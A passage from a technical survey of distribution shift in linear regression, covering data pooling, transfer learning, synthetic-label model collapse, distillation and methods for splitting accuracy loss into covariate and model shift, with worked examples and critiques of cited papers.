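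$$\frac{\|\delta\|^2}{\|\beta_T\|^2} < \frac{d-n}{d-n_S} - \frac{d^2}{(d-n_S)(d-n_T)}\cdot\frac{1}{\text{SNR}} .$$

With $d=600$, $n_T=100$ and $n_S=300$, the right side is $0.667-2.4/\text{SNR}$. At an SNR of 10, pooling helps if the squared gap is below about 43% of the squared signal. At an SNR of 3.6 or less, pooling always hurts, even if the two populations are identical.

Interpolation causes this harm because pooling brings the sample size closer to the number of features. At a ratio of 3.6 with $\sigma^2=1$ and identical populations, the interpolator has a risk of 3.2 with or without the source data. With the best ridge penalty, the risk is 3.1 on target data alone and 2.0 on the pooled data. Song and colleagues also warn that at very low ratios, predicting zero can beat both interpolators. In this example, predicting zero beats the target-only interpolator below a ratio of 1.2.

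The direction of the gap matters when the features have unequal variances. Song and colleagues give formulas for inputs with a single high-variance direction. As in ridge regression, the cross term lowers the risk if the target coefficient in that direction lies between zero and the source coefficient.

The formulas for model shift also hold for a broad class of non-Gaussian inputs, and simulations with inputs derived from human genomic data support this. Hospitals could compute the pooled interpolator by sharing only $X^\top X$ and $X^\top y$ from each site, rather than individual patient records.

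#### Covariate shift and the interpolator

Song and colleagues find that when the source and target have equal coefficients, $\Sigma_T = I$, and the source variances come in reciprocal pairs, covariate shift lowers the pooled risk if $n_S < d/2$ and raises it if $n_S > d/2$. The threshold is now half the number of features instead of the target sample size.

With fewer than $d/2$ source samples, the interpolator can fit their noise using small coefficients on the high-variance half of the features. With more, it also has to use the low-variance half, which requires large coefficients. For $d=600$, $n_S=200$ and $n_T=100$, the variance falls from $\sigma^2$ towards $\sigma^2/3$ as the shift grows. If $n_S$ is 400 instead, the variance starts at $5\sigma^2$ and rises without limit.

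Song and colleagues state this result for any coefficient vector, but it holds only if the signal is spread evenly over the features, as it is in their simulations. Suppose $n_S=200$, the source variances are 4 and 1/4, and the whole signal lies in the low-variance half of the features. Their formula then gives a bias of $0.69\|\beta\|^2$, compared with $0.5\|\beta\|^2$ without the shift. At a signal-to-noise ratio of 10, this increase in bias exceeds any possible reduction in variance.

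### One pooled model or several separate ones

Instead of pooling the data, an analyst can fit a model to each population and average the fitted coefficients, a form of ensembling. Ramchandran and Mukherjee (2026), in *Pooling Versus Ensembling for Ridge Regression Under Covariate Shift*, compare the two methods when both populations have the same true coefficients. They conclude that if those coefficients are random, a pooled ridge regression with the best penalty always outperforms an average of separately tuned ridge regressions.

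The earlier result that ridge regression is the best linear estimator on average, whatever the target inputs are, applies to the pooled data. An average of separate ridge fits is also linear in the outputs, so on average it cannot do better than ridge regression on the pooled data.

In simulations with 2,000 cases in two equal clusters and 250 to 6,000 features, the averaged model's error was 1.06 to 1.62 times the pooled model's. The clusters differed only in the mean of their inputs, and splitting the data at random gave the same results. The experiment therefore measures the increase in error from splitting a sample more than the effect of covariate shift.

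Without a penalty, the comparison between pooling and averaging depends on $d$. For two equal clusters and $d < n/2$, the averaged model has $(n-d)/(n-2d)$ times the excess risk of the pooled one, or 1.5 times with 500 features and 2,000 cases. When $d$ exceeds $n$, pooling wins only if the signal-to-noise ratio is above about 7.9 at $d = 1.5n$ and 4.1 at $d = 3n$. Averaging two interpolators reduces the noise they have fitted, much as a ridge penalty would. The paper's introduction describes a much broader advantage for pooling than its own formula supports.

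Separate fits have a real advantage when the coefficients differ, because the analyst can give the source less weight. Let $V_S$ and $V_T$ be the variance terms of the two least squares fits on the target. Putting weight $a$ on the source estimate gives an expected risk of

$$a^2(G+V_S) + (1-a)^2V_T, \qquad\text{which is lowest at}\qquad a = \frac{V_T}{V_T+V_S+G}.$$

The lowest risk is $V_T(G+V_S)/(V_T+V_S+G)$, which is always below $V_T$, so source data with the right weight never hurts on average. In the example with $\mu=0.45$ and 300 samples from each population, this weight is 0.19 and the risk is 0.101, compared with 0.172 for pooling and 0.125 for target data alone.

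The analyst has to estimate $G$, and can do so from the squared distance between the two estimates, weighted by $\Sigma_T$, because its expected value is $V_T+V_S+G$. Dividing $V_T$ by the observed squared distance gives an estimate of the best weight, as in James–Stein shrinkage. The observed value is typically within 10–20% of its expectation with 100 features, but is much less reliable with only a handful.

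Yang and colleagues found in simulations that a pooled model did better than such an average when they tuned both. But the pooled model had a ridge penalty as well as a weight for each population, while the average had only one tuning parameter. Both also used a labelled validation set as large as the training set, which an analyst with few target labels would not have.

### An estimator for a bounded gap

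A single weight treats all directions alike. Lei and colleagues instead combine the least squares estimates $\hat\beta_S$ and $\hat\beta_T$ with two matrices, $\hat\beta = A_1\hat\beta_S + A_2\hat\beta_T$. The error is then

$$(A_1+A_2-I)\,\beta_T + A_1\delta + \text{noise}.$$

Under their limits $\|\beta_T\|\le r$ and $\|\delta\|\le\gamma$, they choose the matrices to minimize an upper bound on the worst-case risk:

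$$2r^2\big\|(A_1+A_2-I)^\top\Sigma_T(A_1+A_2-I)\big\| + 2\gamma^2\big\|A_1^\top\Sigma_TA_1\big\| + \frac{\sigma^2}{n_S}\operatorname{tr}\big(\Sigma_TA_1\hat\Sigma_S^{-1}A_1^\top\big) + \frac{\sigma^2}{n_T}\operatorname{tr}\big(\Sigma_TA_2\hat\Sigma_T^{-1}A_2^\top\big).$$

Here $\|\cdot\|$ is the largest eigenvalue, and $\hat\Sigma_T$ comes from the labelled target sample. The paper omits $\Sigma_T$ from the two variance terms, but it belongs there because the target risk weights every error by $\Sigma_T$. The paper's formula for pure covariate shift includes it.

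The factors of 2 replace a cross term, as in the earlier bound for the interpolator, and this makes the problem a convex program. It at most doubles the worst-case risk compared with the best linear estimator. If $\hat\Sigma_S$ and $\Sigma_T$ share their eigenvectors, the risk is also at most 27 times that of the best estimator of any kind, compared with a factor of 1.25 for covariate shift alone.

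The factor of 27 is a guarantee for all cases, and the actual loss can be much smaller. In the example with $\mu=0.45$, suppose $r$ is very large, $\gamma^2 = 0.405$ and both matrices are multiples of the identity. The program then puts a weight of 0.12 on the source, and the risk is 0.105, compared with the optimal 0.101.

Lei and colleagues tested the estimator with 50 features, 2,000 source samples, 500 target samples and noise variance 1. It had a lower error than ridge regression on either sample alone at every gap they tried, from 0 to $r$. The percentage improvement over the better of the two was largest when the gap was about $0.2r$. Combining source and target data helps most when they are about equally useful, which was probably the case at that gap. The comparison did not include a pooled ridge regression or a simple weighted average, so it does not show how much of the improvement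 comes from using matrices.

### Sparse gaps

If the source and target differ in only a few coefficients, an analyst has much less to estimate from the target sample. Suppose $\beta_S$ is known exactly and only five of 100 coefficients differ. An analyst who knows which five can subtract $x^\top\beta_S$ from the target outputs and regress the remainder on those five inputs. With 300 target samples and $\sigma=1/2$, the risk is about $0.25\times5/295=0.004$, compared with 0.125 for the target-only fit. Finding the five coefficients from the data typically multiplies this risk by a factor of order $\log d$, or about 4.6 here, so most of the gain remains. The size of the five differences hardly affects the risk of this method, but it determines whether the source data help in plain pooling.

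Li, Cai and Li (2020), in *Transfer Learning for High-dimensional Linear Regression*, study this approach with several possible sources. When it is known which sources are similar enough to the target to be informative, their estimator reaches the best possible convergence rate, which is faster than any rate from target data alone. For the more realistic case where this is unknown, they propose Trans-Lasso, which uses the data to determine how to use each source and is robust to uninformative ones. It improved predictions of gene expression in one tissue by using data from other tissues. According to Yang and colleagues, the theory requires all populations to have the same second-moment matrix, so it does not cover covariate shift.

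### Labels that come from another model

Many training sets now contain outputs from another model. This is the teacher–student case from earlier, and it is pure model shift if the synthetic inputs have the same distribution as the real ones. *Strong Model Collapse* (Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues, 2024) analyses ridge regression on a mixture of real and synthetic data. The risk is the sum of the usual bias and variance and one extra term. With no penalty and equal-variance features, that term equals the gap term in the pooled formula of Yang and colleagues.

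As the sample grows at a fixed synthetic share $p$, the extra term approaches $p^2G$, where $G$ is now an average over random gaps. The paper states this limit without $\Sigma$, although its general formula includes it. More data from the same mixture cannot lower the risk below this limit. Dohmatob and colleagues call this strong model collapse and say that a synthetic share of 1% is enough to cause it.

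However, the floor at 1% is only one ten-thousandth of $G$. If $G$ equals the noise variance, the ordinary variance falls to that level only at about 10,000 samples per feature. "Collapse" here means that improvement eventually stops, not that the model becomes bad. Dohmatob and colleagues report that experiments with GPT-2 language models and small image networks confirm the theory. They also find that larger models can suffer more from poor synthetic data, although this can reverse once the model has more parameters than samples.

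The weight on the synthetic data has to shrink to zero as the real sample grows, because a fixed lower weight does not remove the floor. The best weight in the averaging formula shrinks at a rate of about $1/n_T$. *Learning with Synthetic Data via SGD in High-Dimensional Linear Regression* (2026) lists several later studies of how to avoid collapse or benefit from synthetic data.

A model with the wrong coefficients can even be a better teacher than the truth. Ildiz, Gozeten and colleagues (2024), in *High-dimensional Analysis of Knowledge Distillation*, study a student that interpolates a teacher's labels on target inputs, with more features than samples. Let $s_i$ be the variance of feature $i$. On average, the student learns a fraction $p_i = s_i/(s_i+\tau)$ of the teacher's coefficient, where $\tau$ is such that the fractions add up to $n$. From their risk formula, the best teacher coefficient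 is

$$b_i = \frac{p_i}{p_i^2+v(1-p_i)^2}\,\beta_i, \qquad v = \frac{\sum_j p_j^2}{n-\sum_j p_j^2}.$$

The best teacher exaggerates the coefficients of high-variance features, which offsets the student's shrinkage. It understates the coefficients of low-variance features, because the student learns little about them and the part it doesn't learn acts as noise. If all features have the same variance, $b_i=\beta_i$ and true labels are best.

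For example, suppose there are twice as many features as samples and no label noise. Half of the features have variance 10, the other half have variance 1, and each group contributes half of the signal variance. The best teacher then multiplies the true coefficients by 1.12 in the first group and by 0.23 in the second.

| Labels and student | Excess risk as a share of signal variance |
|---|---|
| True labels, interpolating student | 0.87 |
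| True labels, ridge regression with the best penalty | 0.73 |
| Teacher that uses only the high-variance features, interpolating student | 0.58 |
| Best possible teacher, interpolating student | 0.55 |

A teacher that ignores half of the features thus produces a better student than the true labels do. Ildiz and colleagues offer this as one explanation of weak-to-strong generalization, in which a strong model learns from a weaker one and surpasses it. Constructing the best teacher requires knowing $\beta_T$, so the result shows a limit on what distillation could achieve rather than a practical method. They also show that when the feature variances follow a power law, even the best teacher does not change the exponent of the rate at which risk falls with more data.

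Ildiz and colleagues also state that for any covariate shift between covariance matrices with the same eigenvectors, training on target inputs labeled by some teacher would give the same risk. This claim would make the two shifts interchangeable, but cannot be true in general when the labels are noisy. Multiplying all source inputs by 10 while keeping the coefficients the same divides the variance by 100, whereas changing the teacher's coefficients leaves the variance unchanged. If the noise is large enough, no teacher can match the lower risk that the scaled inputs give.

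## Telling the two shifts apart in real data

A labelled target sample too small to fit a new model can still show how much accuracy the source model has lost and how much of that loss comes from each shift. The split affects the choice of remedy, since reweighting can help against covariate shift, while model shift calls for target labels or better inputs.

### Changing one thing at a time

Take a fixed predictor. Let $r_S(x)$ be its average loss on source cases with inputs $x$, and $r_T(x)$ its average loss on target cases with the same inputs. The standard split changes the inputs first and the outcomes second:

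$$\mathbb{E}_T[r_T]-\mathbb{E}_S[r_S] = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_T[r_S]-\mathbb{E}_S[r_S]}_{\text{covariate shift}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_T[r_T-r_S]}_{\text{model shift}} .$$

The quantity $\mathbb{E}_T[r_S]$ is the loss in an imaginary population with the target's inputs and the source's outcomes. The analyst can estimate it by reweighting source cases. If the analyst changes the outcomes first instead, the imaginary population has the source's inputs and the target's outcomes, and the shares of the change in loss attributed to each shift are usually different.

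In the running example, let the predictor be $\beta_S$ itself, so there is no estimation error. Then $r_S(x) = 1$ and $r_T(x) = 1+0.09\,x_2^2$, and the total change is 0.09.

| Order | Covariate shift | Model shift |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs first | 0 | 0.09 |
| Outcomes first | 0.081 | 0.009 |
| Average of both orders | 0.0405 | 0.0495 |

If we change the inputs first, covariate shift adds no error, because $\beta_S$ predicts equally well at every input as long as the source relation holds. The results for the two orders differ by 0.081, the same interaction term as for least squares. Averaging over both orders, as the Shapley value from game theory does, divides the interaction equally between the two shifts, but this is also just a convention.

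All these splits depend on the distribution of $y$ given $x$, not on the coefficients, so if $\delta$ is nonzero only because the analyst fitted a line to a curve, the whole loss counts as covariate shift.

### Comparing outcomes on shared inputs

The two-step formula needs source outcomes at every target input. If the source hospital treats only adults, $r_S$ is undefined for children. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, therefore compare outcomes only on inputs that are reasonably common in both populations. They define a shared population whose input density is proportional to

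$$\frac{p_S(x)\,p_T(x)}{p_S(x)+p_T(x)},$$

which is small wherever either density is small. If $\mathbb{E}_C$ is the average over this population, the change in loss is

$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_C[r_S]-\mathbb{E}_S[r_S]}_{\text{harder common cases}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_C[r_T-r_S]}_{\text{model shift}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_T[r_T]-\mathbb{E}_C[r_T]}_{\text{new cases}} .$$

The term for harder common cases is large if the target has more of the cases that the model already predicted poorly in the source, and reweighting may then be enough. A large model shift term means cases with the same inputs have different outcomes in the source and target, so the analyst needs target labels or additional inputs. If the term for new cases is large, the model predicts poorly on inputs that are rare or absent in the source, and the analyst should collect labels for those.

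An analyst can estimate the terms with the same kind of classifier used for importance weights. Let $\pi(x)$ be its predicted probability that a case comes from the target. With equal sample sizes, weighting source cases by $\pi(x)$ and target cases by $1-\pi(x)$ makes both samples resemble the shared population. The weighted average losses in the source and target samples then estimate $\mathbb{E}_C[r_S]$ and $\mathbb{E}_C[r_T]$, respectively. These weights never exceed 1, whereas importance weights can be arbitrarily large. Repeating the calculation on resampled data gives standard errors. The method only works for losses that are averages over cases, so it cannot directly split a drop in F1-score like the one at the Boston hospitals.

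Cai and colleagues tried the method on models that predict employment from US census data and on models that classify land use from satellite images. The table gives the loss of accuracy in percentage points.

| Source and target | Harder common cases | Model shift | New cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| West Virginia to Maryland, education not recorded | 0.8 | 6.3 | 1.4 |
| Only people up to age 25, to everyone | 0.2 | 0.0 | 17.2 |
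| Too many people up to age 25, to everyone | 2.0 | 0.3 | 5.2 |
| Satellite images, ordinary training | 2.8 | 0.0 | 4.6 |
| Satellite images, aligned features | 0.3 | 5.3 | 1.5 |

For the employment models, the method found a cause that was largely known in advance. People in Maryland have more education on average, and education affects employment, so leaving it out creates model shift. Adding education as an input raised accuracy in Maryland from 61% to 70%.

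The recommended remedies are less clear-cut. When young people were merely over-represented, most of the loss was in the term for new cases, for which the recommended remedy is to collect new data. Yet reweighting the existing data raised accuracy from 69% to 80%.

For the satellite images, the method split the loss using each network's learned features as the inputs. One network had been trained to make its features look alike in the source (images from before 2013) and the target (images from 2016 on). This training removed most of the loss from covariate shift but added about as much from model shift, so the total hardly changed. This is a real-data case of a failure that Zhao and colleagues had shown in an artificial example.

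The term for new cases uses the target's outcomes, so it can include losses that only a coefficient gap could cause. In the running example with Gaussian inputs, the square of the second input averages about 0.16 in the shared population. The method would therefore assign 0.014 of the loss to model shift and 0.076 to new cases, even though the new inputs would cause no loss for $\beta_S$ if the coefficients had stayed the same.

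A poor classifier biases the result in the opposite direction. If it cannot separate the populations, every case gets the same weight and the whole loss counts as model shift. A logistic regression without the squared inputs would have this effect in the running example.

### Subgroups with large losses

The average loss can be small even when some people have large losses. In the running example, the average loss from the gap is 0.09, but it is about 0.50 among the 5% of target cases whose second input is furthest from zero.

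Singh, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Who experiences large model decay and why?*, search for such groups with a method called SHIFT. The analyst chooses a minimum group size and a tolerance $\tau$. For model shift, SHIFT tests the hypothesis that

$$\mathbb{E}_T[r_T-r_S \mid x\in A] \le \tau$$

for every subgroup $A$ that is large enough in both populations. A similar test covers covariate shift. SHIFT uses part of the data to estimate $r_S$ and $r_T$ and to pick a candidate group, such as all cases where the estimated difference exceeds $\tau$. It then tests that group on the rest of the data, which prevents a chance pattern from counting as evidence for itself. A group that is missing from the source, such as children in the earlier example, is outside the scope of the test.

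If SHIFT finds a group, it looks for a few variables that could explain the loss. For model shift, it checks whether correcting the source's predicted probabilities using only those variables would account for the change. It flags a set of variables when a statistical test does not reject this explanation. The test rejects few explanations when the sample is small, so a flag is a reason to investigate those variables but not proof that they are the cause.

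Detecting model shift in a subgroup takes a lot of data. In a simulation with 8,000 cases from each population, SHIFT detected it in 56% of repetitions, compared with 26% for the better of two older tests. SHIFT detected covariate shift in 94%.

Singh and colleagues also applied SHIFT to a readmission model transferred from an academic hospital to a safety-net hospital, which serves patients regardless of their ability to pay. Accuracy fell by 6.1 points on average, but by 15.4 points in a subgroup containing 41.8% of the target patients. The leading explanation for both shifts was the number of emergency visits, which the two hospitals extracted from their records differently. After the researchers corrected this, the test for covariate shift was no longer significant.

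A single recording error can cause both shifts in a linear model. If one hospital's system counts every visit twice, the recorded number of visits doubles and its best coefficient halves. Correcting the data is then enough, without reweighting or a new model.

A second study transferred a model of public health insurance coverage from Nebraska to Louisiana. The model's accuracy fell by 13.7 points overall and by 19.4 points in a subgroup containing about half of the Louisiana cases. Updating the model only for that subgroup and the flagged demographic variables gave an AUC (the probability of ranking a covered person above an uncovered one) of 0.748, compared with 0.730 for retraining the whole model. The confidence intervals overlap, so this is only weak evidence that the targeted update is better overall.

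### Which shift dominates

Early work on tabular data mostly measured how much performance dropped. Gardner, Popović and Schmidt (2023), in *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift*, assembled 15 prediction tasks in areas such as health, finance and education. A well-tuned model's accuracy fell by 1 to 34 points. Source accuracy and the change in how common each label was together explained 99% of the variation in target accuracy. But either shift can change how common a label is, so this result does not show which one caused the drop, and Gardner and colleagues did not set out to separate them.

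Liu, Wang and colleagues, in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, did so in the same year, using the method of Cai and colleagues. They studied 169 source–target pairs from US census and traffic data in which accuracy fell by more than 8 points. Model shift was the main cause in most of them. The paper's introduction puts the share at 80%, while a later section says that model shift caused more than half of the loss in 87% of the pairs. They also examined seven examples in more detail:

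| Prediction task and shift | Accuracy lost (points) | Share from model shift |
|---|---|---|
| Long taxi rides, New York to Bogotá | 16.1 | 100% |
| Income, California to Puerto Rico | 10.3 | 89% |
| Change of address, Mississippi to Hawaii | 8.3 | 82% |
| Public insurance, Nebraska to Louisiana | 16.5 | 62% |
| Accident severity, California to Oregon | 21.6 | 60% |
| Public insurance, New York State, 2010 to 2017 | 6.4 | 13% |
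| Income, younger to older Californians | 11.2 | 0% |

Liu and colleagues constructed the last example artificially because, among the natural shifts, covariate shift was prominent only in comparisons over time. Tabular datasets do not always show model shift, however. In five popular datasets, a model trained on the largest demographic group did nearly as well on the smallest group as a model trained on the smallest group itself.

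The type of shift also affects how useful source accuracy is for choosing a model. Across thousands of models, source accuracy explained 75–84% of the variation in target accuracy in the two examples where covariate shift dominated, but only 4–51% in the other five. The strong relationship between source and target accuracy in TableShift does not contradict this, because TableShift pools 15 tasks that differ in difficulty.

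These percentages may not carry over to linear models. The reference model was XGBoost, which combines many decision trees and can fit curves. A linear model would also lose accuracy where the relation is curved, and that loss would count as covariate shift. Many pairs share a source, so they are not independent, and the sample excludes pairs with smaller losses.

Larger studies have found the same thing, though mostly with similar data and some of the same researchers. The August 2025 revision of *Rethinking Distribution Shifts* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) covers eight datasets and 45 methods. Model shift is again the most common kind, and methods designed for robustness do no better than ordinary ones. In *Toward a inductive modeling language for distribution shifts*, Namkoong suggests this is because the worst-case populations these methods optimize for do not resemble the real targets.

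#### Why tables and images differ

Liu and colleagues suggest that model shift is common in tabular data because important variables are missing. For instance, census data leave out many things that affect a person's income.

English proficiency was one of the missing variables in the move from California to Puerto Rico. Adding it as an input reduced the loss of accuracy from 10.3 to 2.1 points. It made no significant difference in the move from California to South Dakota, so the analyst has to choose new inputs for each target.

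An image usually contains everything a person needs to label it. If people in both populations apply the same labelling rule, the same image gets the same label, and only the mix of images can change. This fits the satellite results, where ordinary training showed no measurable model shift. The argument no longer holds if the labels are noisy or the model uses features that have lost some of the relevant information.

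If missing variables change the relation between inputs and outcome, a few target labels should help most where model shift is strongest. Zeng, Liu and colleagues tested this in *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024), using 7,650 pairs of US states and prediction tasks. They turned each table row into text, used a language model to convert the text into numerical features, and trained a small neural network on these features. For public insurance coverage, further training on 32 labelled target cases improved performance by 1.2 points on average, but by 5.4 points in the 500 pairs with the worst shifts.

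### Predicting model shift from covariate shift

All the methods described so far need target labels. Without them, the analyst has to assume something about $\delta$. Replications of experiments are good for testing such assumptions, because many sites run the same study and record both inputs and outcomes.

Jin, Guo and Rothenhäusler (2023), in *Diagnosing the role of observable distribution shift in scientific replications*, broke down the differences between original behavioural experiments and their replications. They found little evidence that differences in recorded inputs, such as age or gender, contributed much, though in some cases the data were too noisy to tell.

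Jin, Egami and Rothenhäusler (2024), in *Beyond Reweighting*, asked whether the visible shift in inputs can predict the size of the unseen model shift. They analysed 680 studies from two replication projects, covering 25 hypotheses at 65 sites. For each pair of sites, they predicted one site's estimate using only its participants' characteristics and the full data from the other site.

Let $\phi$ be a quantity whose average is the result of interest. In most of these experiments, it is a rescaled outcome whose average is the treatment effect. Let $\phi_S(x)$ be its expected value at inputs $x$ in the source. The two measures are

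$$t_{Y\mid X} = \frac{\big|\mathbb{E}_T[\phi-\phi_S(x)]\big|}{\operatorname{sd}_S\big(\phi-\phi_S(x)\big)}, \qquad t_X = \sqrt{\frac1d\sum_{j=1}^d\frac{\big(\mathbb{E}_T[x_j]-\mathbb{E}_S[x_j]\big)^2}{\operatorname{Var}_S(x_j)}} .$$

The conditional measure $t_{Y\mid X}$ is the model shift in units of the variation that the inputs don't explain. The covariate measure $t_X$ is a typical difference between input means, in units of each input's standard deviation.

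In most pairs of sites, $t_{Y\mid X}$ was no larger than $t_X$. Jin and colleagues used this to build prediction intervals centred on the reweighted source estimate and wide enough to allow for a model shift of up to $t_X$. For most hypotheses, these intervals reached the intended 95% coverage. Intervals that assumed pure covariate shift fell short of 95%, and intervals based on a worst case were much wider. An analyst with data from earlier studies can use them to choose a different limit.

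The result can hold even when the inputs explain little, because the measures are standardized. Suppose the inputs explain 1% of the variance of $\phi$, and $\phi$ has a standard deviation of 1. If the expected value $\phi_S(x)$ and the unexplained part each shift by 0.2 of their own standard deviations, the change in inputs moves the mean of $\phi$ by 0.02 and model shift moves it by 0.20. Model shift then has ten times the effect, although the two shifts are equal on the standardized scale.

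To explain the pattern, Jin and colleagues model the target as a random distortion of the source. They divide the source population into many small groups of equal size, defined by recorded and unrecorded characteristics, and multiply the size of each group by an independent random factor. Every standardized average then moves by a random amount of similar size, whether or not it involves recorded variables. With many uncorrelated inputs, $t_{Y\mid X}$ can still exceed $t_X$ in up to about 32% of pairs under this model, so the evidence that $t_{Y\mid X}$ stays below $t_X$ is mainly empirical.

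#### Beyond behavioural experiments

If the pattern also held for regression coefficients, it would supply the limit on $\delta$ that several earlier methods require. Suppose the source inputs are uncorrelated, with mean zero and variance 1, and the shift is small. For $\phi = x_j y$, the unexplained part is $x_j(y-x^\top\beta_S)$. Its standard deviation in the source is $\sigma$, and its average in the target is about $-\delta_j$. Assuming $t_{Y\mid X}\le t_X$ for every input then gives

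$$\delta^\top\Sigma_T\,\delta \;\lesssim\; d\,\sigma^2\,t_X^2 .$$

With 10 inputs and $t_X = 0.1$, the gap would add at most about a tenth of the noise variance to the target error. But this is an extrapolation, since the replication studies tested only treatment effects and averages.

It would also fail when the coefficients change while $t_X$ is zero. This happens in the frailty example and when the price of dialysis rises. It also happens in the running example, where the inputs change but $t_X$ is still zero because it compares only their means.

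Jin and colleagues limit their claim to settings like the replication projects, where every site tried to run the same study and the differences were accidental. Their counterexample is recruiting university students at one site and only middle-aged people at another. Hospitals and states differ for systematic reasons, such as who they serve and what things cost, so the random model is much less plausible there. The census results cannot show whether the model holds for states, because they are reported as shares of lost accuracy rather than as standardized shifts.

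## Linear models on top of neural network features

Most neural networks end in a linear layer. The earlier layers turn an input $x$ into a vector of features $h(x)$, and the last layer predicts $h(x)^\top b$. Freezing the earlier layers and fitting only $b$ gives a linear model in $h(x)$, so the formulas for linear models apply. $\Sigma_S$ and $\Sigma_T$ are then the second-moment matrices of the features, and $\delta$ is the difference between the best coefficients on those features for the two distributions.

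Covariate shift and model shift both depend on the network that produces the features. Features with the same distribution in both populations can turn pure covariate shift into pure model shift, as in the example from Zhao and colleagues.

### Random features under covariate shift

Tripuraneni, Adlam and Pennington (2021), in *Covariate Shift in High-Dimensional Random Feature Regression*, study a network of this kind. Its hidden layer has $N$ units with fixed random weights, and ridge regression fits the last layer. The inputs are Gaussian, and the output is a linear function of them plus noise, with random coefficients that are the same in both populations. The formulas are for the proportional limit, where $N$ grows in proportion to $d$ and $n_S$. In this limit, the network can learn only the linear part of any relation.

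The hidden layer adds an implicit ridge penalty $\omega$. For ReLU units, which replace negative values with zero, $\omega$ is about 0.36 when the inputs have an average variance of 1. This value is on a scale where the signal variance is 1 and the best total penalty equals the noise variance $\sigma^2$.

Let $s_i$ and $t_i$ again be the source and target variances along the source's $i$-th eigenvector. A shift is hard if the ratio $t_i/s_i$ is larger in directions where the source varies less and the total variance does not fall. It is easy if the ratio is larger where the source varies more and the total variance does not rise. For least squares, a hard shift always raises $\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma_T\Sigma_S^{-1})$. For random features with equal total variance in source and target, Tripuraneni and colleagues prove that a harder shift always gives a higher bias, and also a higher total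 error if $\sigma^2\le\omega$.

With more noise, the order can reverse, so that an easy shift gives a larger error than a hard one. The implicit penalty keeps the coefficients small in weak directions, so most of the fitted noise ends up in strong directions, which an easy shift weights more heavily. Choosing the best penalty for the target restores the order. Tripuraneni and colleagues prove this for unlimited $N$ and find it numerically in one case with finite $N$.

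Many pairs of shifts cannot be ranked by difficulty. In an example with four groups of directions, one ratio out of order was enough to make the ranking of two shifts depend on the number of hidden units and the activation function.

The table applies their formulas to one of their examples, with two samples per input, ReLU units, $\sigma^2 = 0.01$ and no explicit penalty. In the source data, a quarter of the directions have variance 3 and the rest 1/3. The easy shift changes these variances to 3.6 and 0.13, and the hard shift to 0.4 and 1.2.

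| Hidden units per sample | Excess risk, source | Easy target | Hard target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.256 | 0.205 | 0.479 |
| 10 | 0.093 | 0.059 | 0.244 |
| unlimited | 0.073 | 0.040 | 0.215 |

Tripuraneni and colleagues conclude that larger models are more robust, because the difference between the errors on the hard target and the source shrinks as $N$ grows, here from 0.22 to 0.14. But the ratio of the two errors rises from 1.9 to 2.9.

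Least squares on the raw inputs also has a far lower excess risk than any of these networks, at 0.010 on the source and 0.027 on the hard target. An implicit penalty of 0.36 is much too large for a noise variance of 0.01. A negative explicit penalty that cancels most of it would lower the unlimited network's risk on the hard target to about 0.026. The result therefore favours large random-feature networks over small ones, but not over a correct linear model.

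#### An exact line

When $N > n_S$ and there is no explicit penalty, the number of hidden units affects the risk only through the factor $n_S/(N-n_S)$. The source and target risks are each a constant plus a multiple of this factor, so plotting one against the other for networks of different sizes gives a straight line. If the total variance is the same in both populations, its slope is

$$\frac{\omega + \mu\,\operatorname{avg}_i\big[t_i/(s_i+\mu)\big]}{\omega + \mu\,\operatorname{avg}_i\big[s_i/(s_i+\mu)\big]},$$

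where $\mu$ is the effective penalty from the exact ridge formula with $\lambda = \omega d/n_S$. The slope is at least 1 for hard shifts and at most 1 for easy ones. In the example, it is 1.44 for the hard shift and 0.90 for the easy one. With fewer hidden units than samples, the relation is strongly curved.

Tripuraneni, Adlam and Pennington compare this prediction with the accuracy of many image classifiers on ImageNet, a large photograph collection, in *Overparameterization Improves Robustness to Covariate Shift in High Dimensions*, a shorter version of the paper. The slope was 1.37 for greyscale copies and 0.95 for images on which human annotators agreed strongly. These slopes match the predicted direction, but the networks learned their features and performed classification, so the theory explains the pattern only by analogy.

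### When source error predicts target error

The theory followed a series of empirical findings. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) evaluated more than 3,000 models, from nearest neighbours to large neural networks, on source and target test sets. They transformed the accuracies with the inverse normal distribution function, which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. On that scale, a linear fit on source accuracy explained 99.7% of the variation in target accuracy for a re-collected version of the CIFAR-10 photographs and 98.4% for satellite images from later years. Changing the amount of training data, the training time or the model size changed both accuracies but rarely moved a model off the fitted line.

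Distance bounds allow a wide range of target errors for each source error, so they do not explain such precise lines. Arbitrary models need not fall on a line either. In the running example, where $\Sigma_S = \operatorname{diag}(1,\,0.1)$ and $\Sigma_T = I$, an error of 0.1 in the first coefficient and an error of 0.32 in the second both give an excess source risk of 0.01. On the target, the first error gives an excess risk of 0.01 and the second gives 0.10. Source error can predict target error only if the models being compared make errors in similar directions.

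#### Regression

LeJeune, Liu and Heckel (2022), in *Monotonic Risk Relationships under Distribution Shifts for Regularized Risk Minimization*, work out when this happens under covariate shift. Suppose that the source inputs have variance 1 in every direction. With many features, ridge-penalized fitting then gives an estimate of the form $a\beta + cg$, where $g$ is a random vector with independent entries of variance 1. The training loss, sample size, penalty and label noise affect only $a$ and $c$. Let $t_\beta$ be the target variance in the direction of $\beta$ and $\bar t$ the average target variance over all directions. The excess risks are

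$$\text{source: } (1-a)^2\|\beta\|^2 + c^2d, \qquad \text{target: } t_\beta\,(1-a)^2\|\beta\|^2 + \bar t\,c^2d .$$

If $t_\beta = \bar t$, the target risk is $\bar t$ times the source risk for every such model. This equality holds, for example, when the coefficients point in a random direction unrelated to the shift. If $t_\beta = 3$ and $\bar t = 1$, source error is not enough to rank the models by target risk, because a model with a source risk of 0.1 has a target risk of 0.3 if that source risk comes entirely from shrinkage, but 0.1 if it comes entirely from noise.

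The theorem also covers source inputs that lie in a subspace and so do not vary in some directions. If the target inputs vary in those directions, every model misses the same part of the signal. This adds a constant to the target risk and leaves the line straight.

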